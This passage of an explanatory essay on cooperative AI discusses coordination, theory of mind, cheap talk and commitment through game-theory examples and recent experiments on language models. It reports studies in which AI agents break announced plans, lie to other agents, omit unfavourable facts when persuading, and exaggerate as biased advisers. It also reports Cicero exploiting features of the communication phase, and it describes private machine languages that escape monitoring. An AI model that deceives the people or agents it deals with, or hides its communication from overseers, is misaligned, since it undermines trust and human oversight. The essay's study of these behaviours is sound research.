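Ana's agent serves her better by pumping heavily, which gives her 4 instead of 3 if Ben's agent pumps lightly and 2 instead of 1 if it pumps heavily. The same is true of Ben's agent, so both pump heavily and each farmer gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both agents had pumped lightly. Better alignment cannot help, because neither agent has misunderstood or disobeyed its owner. Both farmers would have been better off with faulty agents that pumped too little, but neither would have had a reason to buy one.

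An enforceable limit on pumping would also work, and expecting to share the water again next season might too. If each agent pumps moderately until the other pumps heavily, and then pumps heavily ever after, continued moderation is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Switching to heavy pumping brings 4 once and 2 in every later season, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Moderation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The farmers could use the same remedies if they ran the pumps themselves, so the example shows that alignment does not solve the horizontal problem, but not that AI makes it worse.

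Vertical problems can remain even when goals are aligned, because two parties with the same goal may not know how to achieve it together. For example, an Overcooked agent that has trained only with itself plays badly with people, even though it receives exactly the same reward as its human partner.

The two fields also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The third panel in the agenda's figure of kinds of cooperation is titled "Alignment and Safety". Under "understanding", the first of the four capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues include research on learning human preferences, much of which comes from work on alignment. In one branch of this research, a machine tries to infer what people want by watching them when they are unaware of it or indifferent to it. Another branch uses assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but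 only the person knows what that is.

Suppose an assistant has to book a morning or an evening train and thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants the morning one. The right train is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth 0. Having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. Guessing has an expected value of 6 and asking has a value of 9, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure, guessing would be worth 9.5, so it would book without asking. The user has every reason to answer honestly and, as Dafoe and colleagues note, may learn to be a better teacher. But if two users must travel together and want different trains, each may overstate how much their preferred train matters, so the assistant can no longer rely on their answers to choose.

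The Habermas Machine needs both kinds of coordination. It has to learn individual preferences, as an assistant does for its user, to predict how each member will rank a draft. The voting rule then handles the horizontal part by combining the predictions into one choice.

### Would existing institutions be enough?

Researchers who worry about human extinction disagreed over how much the horizontal problem matters. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had spent two years writing ARCHES, a report on such dangers, with David Krueger. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published on 19 November 2020, Critch (2020) argued that progress on aligning one AI system with one person or organisation is not enough for humanity to survive. He considered it a good first step that researchers were in danger of mistaking for the whole job.

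Critch scored ten areas of research by how much new work in them would help with survival, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Six of them were:

| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | working out what a person wants | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | training several agents together | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | people and machines working together | 6 |
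| Computational social choice | algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 |
| Interpretability | how AI systems reach their outputs | 8 |
| Accountability | holding AI systems and their makers answerable | 8 |

So Critch supported the agenda at most in part. He agreed that alignment leaves out the relations between many people and many machines, but he gave a very low score to the field in which most of the agenda's authors worked. He thought it would most likely help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He was more hopeful about research on cooperation between agents that different developers train separately for competitive tasks, since it might prevent destructive conflicts, but he warned that machines could also learn to cooperate in ways that exclude people. He gave the highest scores to areas that could help governments and the public make demands of AI companies,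 since a company finds it harder to call a demand unreasonable once researchers have shown how to meet it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that alignment reduces risk directly, because developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to build very capable systems that do things nobody wants. He also saw two obvious ways to go from one user and one machine to many of each. People can form firms and governments as they do now, and those organisations can use aligned AI. AI systems that represent individuals can also deal with each other through markets and democracies. In a later exchange, he added that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people.

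Christiano thought improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that this work would look much like AI research or that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also expected aligned AI to help people negotiate and draft agreements.

Part of the disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait until a system is reliable enough, so research that improves reliability would mostly bring the release date forward and leave the reliability of the released product about the same. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so they would release a more reliable product if reliability became easier to achieve. The two were discussing research on how systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, but the question matters for any work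 that improves one system at a time.

Critch mainly answered that giving everyone a more powerful and perfectly loyal agent does not automatically make society healthier, and may hasten its destruction. An AI system also has to fit into society, which to him meant being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial to people other than its user. Otherwise, he argued, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured, and competition would intensify. He wanted developers to build in these features from the start instead of hoping that loyal systems would acquire them because their users needed a stable society. He also said he now thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than the misalignment of individual systems.

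*Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface* (Jonker, 2023) gives philosophical support for part of this answer. Even machines that do exactly what their users want affect how people deal with each other. For example, drivers at a four-way stop have to take account of one another, but traffic lights remove most of that need. Jonker conjectures that automation at work could weaken the networks and norms through which people learn to cooperate with strangers. This is a reason to study the social effects of well-aligned machines, but it is not yet evidence that the effects are large.

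Another commenter on Critch's post, Sammy Martin, suggested that studying learning agents might show whether machines coordinate in ways that call for new rules. Christiano agreed that nobody could rule this out in advance, but he was puzzled that Critch considered such work so much more important than alignment, even before accounting for how few people were doing it.

The Fermat project of 2026 offers some support to both Christiano and Martin. The agents had a common goal but still could not organise themselves. The remedy was a shared plan with a searchable record of finished work, which any large human project would also need. This fits Christiano's expectation that familiar methods will carry over. But Anthropic found the plan especially useful because it made up for the agents' failing memory as the work went on, which is closer to Martin's point that machines may need arrangements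 of their own.

The Habermas Machine, too, helps people draft agreements, much as Christiano expected AI to do, and the citizens' assembly is an existing institution. But the machine's critics want people to be able to trace and challenge what it does with their words, which is close to the visible fairness Critch asked for.

Agents with different principals are a harder test. Christiano's markets depend on contracts, but today's AI agents still cannot credibly bind themselves to one. A court can hold the person or company behind an agent to a deal, which may be enough for slow and valuable transactions. Courts are poorly suited to thousands of small deals a minute between agents whose owners are hard to trace. By 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published a report on the risks of many interacting AI systems, but neither that report nor the experiments above can establish whether a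 whole economy of well-aligned agents would be safe.

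## Understanding other agents

Agents with different principals need several capabilities before they can cooperate, and the agenda starts with understanding. Dafoe and colleagues define understanding to include behaviour that is adequately adapted to other agents, with or without conscious reasoning. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating, which invites cooperation in return, and answers defection with defection, which discourages more of it. By this definition, a game theorist who chooses the strategy for these reasons and a player that evolved to use it without reasoning both understand their opponents.

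Researchers can therefore test for understanding by watching what an agent does. But such understanding may be narrow, as it was in the Overcooked agents trained only with copies of themselves.

The agenda lists four things to understand: the world, behaviour, preferences, and beliefs about beliefs. Other agents complicate the world, but they also know things about it. An investor and an entrepreneur may each hold half of the evidence that a business would work, and neither will put in money until they combine it. To keep up a cooperative arrangement, agents need only a fair idea of how the others will respond, which a sports team gets from long practice. Dafoe and colleagues think moving to a new arrangement is often harder, because nobody has experience of it and the agents must imagine it together or reach it by chance. Understanding others' preferences and beliefs matters mainly because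 it helps an agent predict behaviour it has never seen. Psychologists call this understanding theory of mind.

### A partner with unknown preferences

Dafoe and colleagues use a one-sided assurance game to show the value of understanding other agents. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, and would like Row to work on the same problem. Row is happy with either problem as long as they both work on it.

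| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Row's payoff is listed first. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. Then C is worth p − 0.1(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.1 to Row, and D is worth 1 − p. C is better when 2.1p is more than 1.1, so Row chooses C only if p is above 11/21, or about 0.52.

Suppose Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D. Row then expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it chooses D. Column always chooses C, so they end up with 0 and 0.5 when they could have had 1 each. This happened because Row misjudged what Column would do. Row made the best choice given its belief, and neither agent was hostile or careless.

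Learning Column's preferences solves the problem completely. Suppose Row starts at even odds and so plans to choose D. If Row learns that C gives Column a higher payoff whatever Row does, p goes to 1 and Row switches to C, which raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1. If Row learns that Column prefers D, Row still chooses D and gets 1, as it would have anyway. Learning Column's preferences therefore raises Row's payoff by half a point on average. The game is one-sided because Column doesn't need to learn anything about Row.

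### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Column could tell Row what it wants, but agents can't always rely on this. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people probably can't fully state their preferences on broad questions, and may not be conscious of all of them. People may also lie when interests conflict, a problem that assistance games avoid by giving both sides the same payoff. The alternative is to infer preferences from what someone does, but actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A person who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or think the place is closed.

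The problem gets worse when the person is also thinking about the observer. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on bargaining. A Proposer suggests how to divide a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about the money would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse splits they find unfair.

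In an example from Rohin Shah's summary of the argument in his Alignment Newsletter, a Proposer offers a Responder a share of $10, and the Responder always refuses less than $4. The Responder may be building a reputation for toughness to get better offers later. Or it may have committed in advance to refusing unfair offers, perhaps because it dislikes them for their own sake. Both explanations fit every observation, however many there are. If a Proposer believes the reputation explanation and both players know they will play only once, the Proposer offers $1, since a reputation would be useless in that game. If the Responder had in fact committed to refusing unfair offers, it refuses, and both get nothing.

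Clifton's mathematical version has a slightly more forgiving Responder. Scaled to a $10 pot, it considers any offer below $4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer of s dollars is worth s − F, where F is how much the Responder minds the unfairness. Refusing is worth I, the future gain it expects from looking tough. It therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s exceeds F + I. One Responder might have F = $1.50 and I = $0.50, and another F = $0.50 and I = $1.50. Both refuse offers below $2 and accept offers above it, so their records are identical.

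In a game that happens only once, the term I drops out. The first Responder now accepts anything above $1.50 and the second anything above $0.50. A Proposer who cannot tell them apart can offer just over $1.50 and keep about $8.50 for certain, or offer just over $0.50 and keep about $9.50, but only if the Responder is the second kind. The lower offer has the higher expected return if the Proposer is more than about 89.5% sure that the Responder is the second kind (8.5 divided by 9.5). In Clifton's example, the Proposer is 90% sure of this but is facing the first kind, who rejects the low offer.

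Clifton acknowledges that he tilted the example towards a bad outcome. A Proposer who thought the two kinds of Responder equally likely would have played safe and reached a deal. The failure therefore requires a confident mistake as well as ambiguous evidence, but more evidence of the same ambiguous sort would never correct the mistake. A few rounds that everyone knew to be anonymous and final could correct it, because only the first Responder would refuse $1 in them. However, a Responder who profits from looking committed has a strong reason to avoid such a test, and Clifton notes that agents sometimes deliberately hide their private information. Even perfect understanding would not make the result fair, because a Proposer who knew the first Responder's limit would offer barely more than $1.50.

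### Knowing what others know

Agents sometimes need to know what others believe about them. Suppose two tenants each learn by letter that their landlord will give in if both complain. Neither wants to complain alone, and each may doubt that the other has read the letter, and so may not complain. If a neighbour tells them the news while they are together, each sees the other hear it, and the doubt disappears.

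A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Many scholars require this chain to be infinite. Dafoe and colleagues think this is probably too strict for people. They suggest that in practice two or three levels may be enough, or that people may need only be over 90% confident at each level, rather than certain. They also mention eye contact as a possible shortcut to common knowledge. Common knowledge supports social arrangements such as money, and collective action such as revolution.

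More of it is not always better. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players will play exactly three times. With the agenda's payoffs, each gets 1 in a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- In round three there is no future to protect, so a player who knows the length of the game defects.
- In round two, a player defects if it expects defection in round three whatever it does. For this it must know that the other player knows the length.
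- In round one, it must know that the other player knows that it knows.

In a three-round game, reasoning back from the last round to the first takes three levels of knowledge about each other's rationality. Rational players who both have all three levels defect from the start and get nothing, although steady cooperation would have given each of them 3. If both have only two levels, the reasoning stops before round one, and they may still cooperate in that round. The two farmers with a shared well avoid this problem if they expect to share it indefinitely, because no season is known to be the last.

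### Cooperation under time pressure

Besides this theoretical worry, Dafoe and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people may contribute more to a common fund when they have to decide quickly. They suggest that most people may cooperate intuitively, and that thinking further makes them consider defecting. One of their two sources, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), reports ten studies using economic games. In one of these, groups of four anonymous people decided how much to pay into a common project. People who had to decide fast contributed 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait.

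This result was already in doubt when the agenda appeared. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 repetitions of the experiment, all with methods fixed in advance. Across all participants, the hurried group gave 0.37 points less than the group that waited. However, 65.9% of the hurried group had missed the time limit, so a defender of the original finding could argue that most of them had not really been hurried. When the analysis included only people who kept to the time rules, as the 2012 paper's had, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more, compared with 15.31 in the original.

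The larger figure is probably misleading because it leaves out two thirds of one group and only 7.5% of the other, which undoes the random assignment. People who answer fast may be different, for instance because they were sure from the start that they would give. If hurrying had added ten points for the third who met the limit, without affecting anybody else, the full comparison should still have shown a gap of three or four points. The *Registered Replication Report* interprets the two results together as a sign of selection bias and no causal effect.

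The agenda's other source, a 2014 paper by Rand's group, also provides little support. That paper found that the effect shrank over successive studies until it disappeared, according to *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, which also reports several failed attempts to replicate the effect.

The idea still has some support. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, which pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants, gives a reason to expect an effect, which is that intuition favours what usually works best, while deliberation favours what works best in the situation at hand. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports more cooperation under time pressure, using a design in which most people kept to the time limit. But it also notes that none of 12 earlier time-pressure studies by independent groups had found a positive effect. The agenda's suggestion about people's default strategy therefore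 rests on weak evidence. Its point that deeper knowledge can undermine cooperation does not depend on these experiments, since the three-round game is enough to show it.

### Tests on language models

Researchers long tested language models' theory of mind by asking what a character in a story believes. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this ability to predict others from the ability to adapt to them in play, and argues that neither guarantees the other. The agenda's definition of understanding covers both, but an agent that can answer questions about its partner is of little use if it doesn't act on the answers.

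In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation directly by having 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people play against computer opponents. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee does well by predicting the employer. Here the employer was a program that also anticipated the employee's expectations. Over 150 rounds, people averaged about 27 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 26.6, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but rose to 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

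In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. It did better as the opponents reasoned more deeply, whereas people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted models of reasoning to the choices and found that GPT-5 generally adjusted to its opponent's depth, reasoning one level deeper.

Good play does not prove that a model correctly represents what its opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) got around this by using programs as opponents. They could look up each program's beliefs because it kept an explicit estimate of what the other player would do next. The game was a repeated form of hide-and-seek with two choices, in which the seeker wants to match the other player's choice and the hider wants to differ.

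When GPT-5.4 had to work out these estimates from the record of play, its average squared error was 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have got by always answering "50%". When the team replaced the model's estimates with the opponent's true ones, GPT-5.4 chose the best available move in 96.3% of the same 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. It could use a correct belief about its opponent but was poor at forming one. Xie and colleagues caution that a simple rule could also have turned the supplied estimate into the right move, and this part of the study covered only six matches.

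The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 can be reconciled because an agent with only two choices can play well with a bad estimate. Any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the same move. A bad estimate would do more harm in bargaining, where the best offer depends on how sure the Proposer is, as in Clifton's example.

Rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek are games of pure conflict, so these studies share the bias that Dafoe and colleagues complained about in 2020. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) instead tested 17 language models on Hanabi. Players in Hanabi share one score and can see everyone's cards except their own, so they must work out what a teammate's hint means and what each teammate already knows. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced people score about 18 to 23.

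For those scores, the game software told each model what every player could deduce from the hints so far. When four of the best models had to keep track of this themselves, their averages fell by between 1.2 and 3.7 points. Playing with unfamiliar partners had been a serious weakness of earlier learning agents, but the models coped with it fairly well. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Mixed teams with one Grok-3-mini player scored in between, so the stronger model helped its partners even though it had never practised with them.

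## Communication between agents

In the assurance game, Column could have prevented Row's mistake by saying which problem it wanted to work on. But Dafoe and colleagues see four difficulties in communicating: common ground, bandwidth and latency, teaching, and mixed motives. The first three arise even between agents that want exactly the same thing.

Agents need effort once to build common ground, or shared background, and a little more each time they use it. How much common ground they should build depends on what they need to say. Scuba divers agree on a few hand signs, each with one exact meaning, because a misunderstanding could be dangerous. Users of American Sign Language have to learn a whole language, including its ambiguities, but can then discuss anything.

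Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries in a given time, and latency is the delay before a message arrives. A signal takes 3 to 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA cannot steer its Perseverance rover move by move. Instead, engineers send general instructions and the rover finds its own way. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, which is why Washington and Moscow set up a hotline afterwards.

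"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" illustrates teaching with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi better than any person. Dafoe and colleagues think it would be far more useful if people could learn from its inner workings. But a teacher also has to judge what the student is missing and choose suitable lessons, which a strong player may not be able to do. Training a machine to teach is hard because nobody can tell how good a lesson was until the student has learned from it.

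### Invented languages and borrowed ones

In 2020, many researchers hoped that machines would build their own common ground. In work on emergent communication, agents start with meaningless symbols and learn to use them by trial and error. Suppose one agent sees a red or a blue block and can send the symbol 1 or 2, and a second agent has to pick the matching block. At first they succeed only by luck. Each success makes both agents a little more likely to repeat what they did, until they reliably use 1 for one colour and 2 for the other.

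Agents had used such languages to negotiate and solve other tasks together. However, the languages typically lacked compositionality, the building of new meanings from reusable parts, so people could not easily read them or join in. Dafoe and colleagues thought the approach might work well between machines but needed much more work before it could include people.

Language models mostly removed the need for agents to invent their own protocol. Two agents from different companies can now talk in English the first time they meet, and a person can follow the conversation. It is still unclear whether agents will keep using a language that people understand. *GlossoGen* (2026) studies how language changes between language-model agents that work together, compete or swap teams, and treats private languages as a safety risk because no outsider could monitor them. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems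 in which language models exchange their internal representations, the numbers they compute with, instead of words. Earlier researchers trained small networks to develop a protocol from nothing, whereas these systems reuse what a large model has already learned. The newer systems may have more bandwidth, but they leave people without a readable transcript.

### The Stag Hunt

Agents that share a language must still decide whether to believe each other. The agenda introduces this problem with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

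| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column hunting stag. Hunting stag is then worth p − 1.2(1 − p) = 2.2p − 1.2 to Row, and hunting hare is worth 0, so Row hunts stag only if p is above about 0.55. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, both hunt hare. Knowing each other's preferences does not help, because each already knows that the other would like to share a stag but is unsure what the other will do.

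Suppose Row says "Stag". If Column believes it, Column's best response is to hunt stag, and then Row does best by hunting stag too. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call such a message self-committing, because the speaker has a reason to keep to it if it is believed. They call a message self-signalling if the speaker would want it to be believed only when it is true. With the agenda's payoffs, a Row that plans to hunt hare gets 0 whatever Column does, so it gains nothing by lying.

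The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this need not be so. Suppose a hare hunter gains 0.5 when the other hunts stag, perhaps because there is less competition for hares. Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, because 1 is more than 0.5, although Row now needs p to be above about 0.71. But Row wants Column to hunt stag whatever Row itself plans to do, so Row would say "Stag" in either case and Column learns nothing from hearing it. This problem does not arise with the agenda's payoffs.

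Experiments with people suggest that Aumann was partly right. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players announce a choice before playing. When a hare hunter's payoff did not depend on the other player, people announced stag 85% of the time and hunted it 77% of the time. When it did depend on the other player, they announced stag almost as often (81%) but hunted it only 42% of the time, still more than double the 19% rate when nobody could send a message.

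Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found a much stronger effect with one-way messages in a Stag Hunt. One player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and then both chose. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages, even though a hare hunter gained when the other player hunted stag. That gain was only 10 points, while a shared stag was worth 90, which may be why talk worked so well. People were not simply keeping their word out of habit, since in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips, 79% of senders promised to cooperate and only about a tenth of those did. When senders in the Stag Hunt had to choose their move before writing the message, the results came closer to Aumann's prediction.

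### What talk is worth when interests diverge

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs and don't commit anyone to anything. Farrell and Rabin explain its limits with an example in which Sally knows her ability, but the firm that must give her either a demanding job or an easy one does not. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she claims high ability even when she lacks it, so the firm should ignore her claim.

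Between these extremes, vague claims can be credible even when exact ones are not. Let Sally's ability be a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose she wants the firm to think it is higher than it is by an amount b. If the firm took her claims literally, she would add b to her true ability, and if it subtracted b to correct for this, she would add b again. Now suppose b is 0.12 and the firm distinguishes only between "low", meaning below 0.26, and "high". It estimates her ability as the midpoint of the range she claims, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". If her ability is exactly 0.26, she wants the firm to think it is 0.38, which is halfway between the two estimates, so she doesn't mind which she says. If it is below 0.26, she prefers "low" because "high" would exaggerate too much, and if it is above 0.26, she prefers "high".

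In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how much a sender can communicate to a receiver when their interests differ by an amount b. In their main example, at most 7 distinct messages can convey information when b is 0.01, 4 when it is 0.04, 3 when it is 0.08 and 2 when it is 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, talk conveys nothing. In Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, a driver may pretend not to hear the other.

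In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in Sally's place and collected 39,569 messages. The models reported the true number plus their bias instead of sending the vague messages the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about four and a half times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. A user who does not know an AI adviser's bias cannot make this correction. The stronger models could produce vague messages when told how many ranges to use, so they were at least partly capable of the strategy but did not adopt it unprompted.

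Where talk fails, a speaker can sometimes prove a claim by paying for it. In Farrell and Rabin's second case, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. The easy job is worth 0 to her if she is able, because it would bore her, and 1 if she is not. Suppose the firm gives the demanding job only to people who have passed a gruelling course, which costs everyone c. An able Sally gets 2 − c by taking it and 0 otherwise, so she takes it if c is below 2. A less able Sally gets 2 − c by taking it and 1 otherwise, so she takes it only if c is below 1. At any cost between 1 and 2, only the able Sally pays, and the firm can trust the signal. (In real courses the work is usually also easier for able students, which widens the range.)

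The same reasoning resolves Aumann's objection. In the Stag Hunt with the extra 0.5, persuading Column to hunt stag is worth 1 to Row if Row also hunts stag and 0.5 if Row hunts hare. If Row publicly throws away 0.7 first, it can still gain 0.3 by hunting stag, but it would lose 0.2 by hunting hare. Column therefore has reason to believe that Row will hunt stag. However, Row loses most of its gain from cooperating this way.

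### Sharing information for one purpose

Honest parties may also withhold information because they fear others would use it for other purposes. Structured transparency, a term Eric Drexler proposed, means arranging an exchange so that others can use information for one narrow purpose and learn nothing more. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of contact tracing in a pandemic and medical research on many people's health records.

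Three hospitals with 12, 30 and 7 cases of a disease can use a simple form of secure multi-party computation to find their total without revealing their own counts. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 49, but no hospital has seen another's count. Two related techniques are homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with their owners.

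Such methods can partly replace a trusted mediator, who would hear both sides in private and pass on only what they had agreed to share. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) warns that they are not complete solutions by themselves. Two of the hospitals could subtract their own counts from the total to find the third's, and a hospital could still enter a false number to hide an outbreak. The parties' incentive to tell the truth has to come from the design of institutions, since cryptography only protects their secrets.

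### Cicero

The best-known negotiating AI in the years just after the agenda was Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy with full conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that in 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. According to Meta AI, Cicero used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and made a plan. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on more than 40,000 human games, then wrote messages based on that plan.

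It is less clear how much conversation helped Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan's group, which found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not communication. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, also observed unexpected strategies in its negotiating. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Cicero learned to exploit features of the communication phase. These accounts may both be true, since a player can negotiate cleverly and still win mostly through its moves. Cicero needed specialised parts and a lot of human data, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets any language model play the full game.

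### Promises between language models

Language models in simple games respond strongly to cheap talk. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a four-player Stag Hunt. None cooperated until each could send the others a single word, and then cooperation rose to 96.7%. As in the agenda's version, a hare hunter's payoff did not depend on what the others did, so no player had a reason to lie.

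The same team also let agents talk in a game where players pay into a common fund and can punish one another. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, as agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A higher rate of cooperation therefore doesn't guarantee that players are better off, though talk raised both contributions and payoffs when the researchers made contributing far more profitable.

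Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used payoffs that do fit Aumann's objection. In their Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if not. They ran four small models through 19,200 ten-round matches, half of them with messages, across four games. Messages raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheap talk should have no effect. Much of the gain may have come from steadier play rather than trust. Without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between their two actions, even in a game where one action was always better. Across all four models, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

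One agent that lies about its plans can do a lot of damage to cooperation. In El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou's *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four models earned the high payoff only if they all hunted stag, but one of them always announced "stag" and hunted hare. The others hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Models that tended to keep hunting stag earned 0.45 points a round, while those that tended to switch to hare earned 2.42.

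How often models break their word depends heavily on the game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine models departed from an announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. The group's next study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), removed this weakness by having five agents write private plans, make their own public announcements and then act, for ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game that rewards matching effort, to 98.6%, for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually stated the deviation in their private plans.

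One of the six games shows that more honest agents do not always cooperate more. Five diners split a bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. If all order cheaply, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive dish, each gets 2. Five Llama agents nearly always announced "expensive" but ordered cheaply, and they earned 2.99 on average. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, the agents at first announced "cheap" but ordered the expensive dish. Within a few rounds they announced the expensive dish truthfully and trusted each other more, but they still earned only 2.

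A single Llama agent did far worse than the four Claude agents it was grouped with, averaging 0.02 to their 2.62, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds. When the Claude agents announced that they would order a cheap dish, Llama tended to order one too, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish anyway. This is a problem of common ground, because the agents all spoke English but did not share an understanding of what an announcement commits the speaker to.

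Telling models not to lie may not stop them from deceiving each other. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that agents in a survival game acted differently from how they had said they would 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% of the time when the rules permitted it. Some of the agents may have changed their minds rather than lied. In *Verification Required* (2026), one language model tried to persuade another. A disclosure rule largely stopped the persuading model from inventing facts, but it began to leave out unfavourable ones instead.

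Honest agents also need to be believed. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows which room is deadly. At least one of the others walked into it in 94% of all runs. The rate was about the same whether the informed agent lied or tried to steer the others away without explaining why, and only full disclosure of the danger made a difference.

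## Commitments that hold

Two agents can understand each other perfectly, speak honestly and believe what they hear, and still miss a gain they both want. Conitzer's lecture slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, show this with a version of the agenda's blocked car park. One driver is waiting for a space, and a second is stuck behind. If the first stays put, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If the first moves aside and the second drives on, they get 4 and 1. If the second takes the space instead, they get 0 and 3. Both drivers know all this. The second would take the space and has no way to bind itself to drive on, so the first stays put, and each gets one point less than if the first had moved and the second had driven on.

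Dafoe and colleagues note that the Prisoner's Dilemma often counts as the hardest two-by-two problem of this kind. Their payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1.5, whatever the other does. As at the farmers' shared well, both therefore defect and get 0 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both cooperated. More information would not help, because neither player is mistaken about anything. An unenforceable promise would not help either, because a player would still gain 0.5 by breaking it.

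Now suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating is its best reply, and it doesn't have to promise anything in return. An unconditional promise would fail, because Column could defect and get 1.5. But the conditional promise is harder to make, because Row has to find out what Column does, or reliably predict it, before making its own move.

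### Who gets to commit first

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

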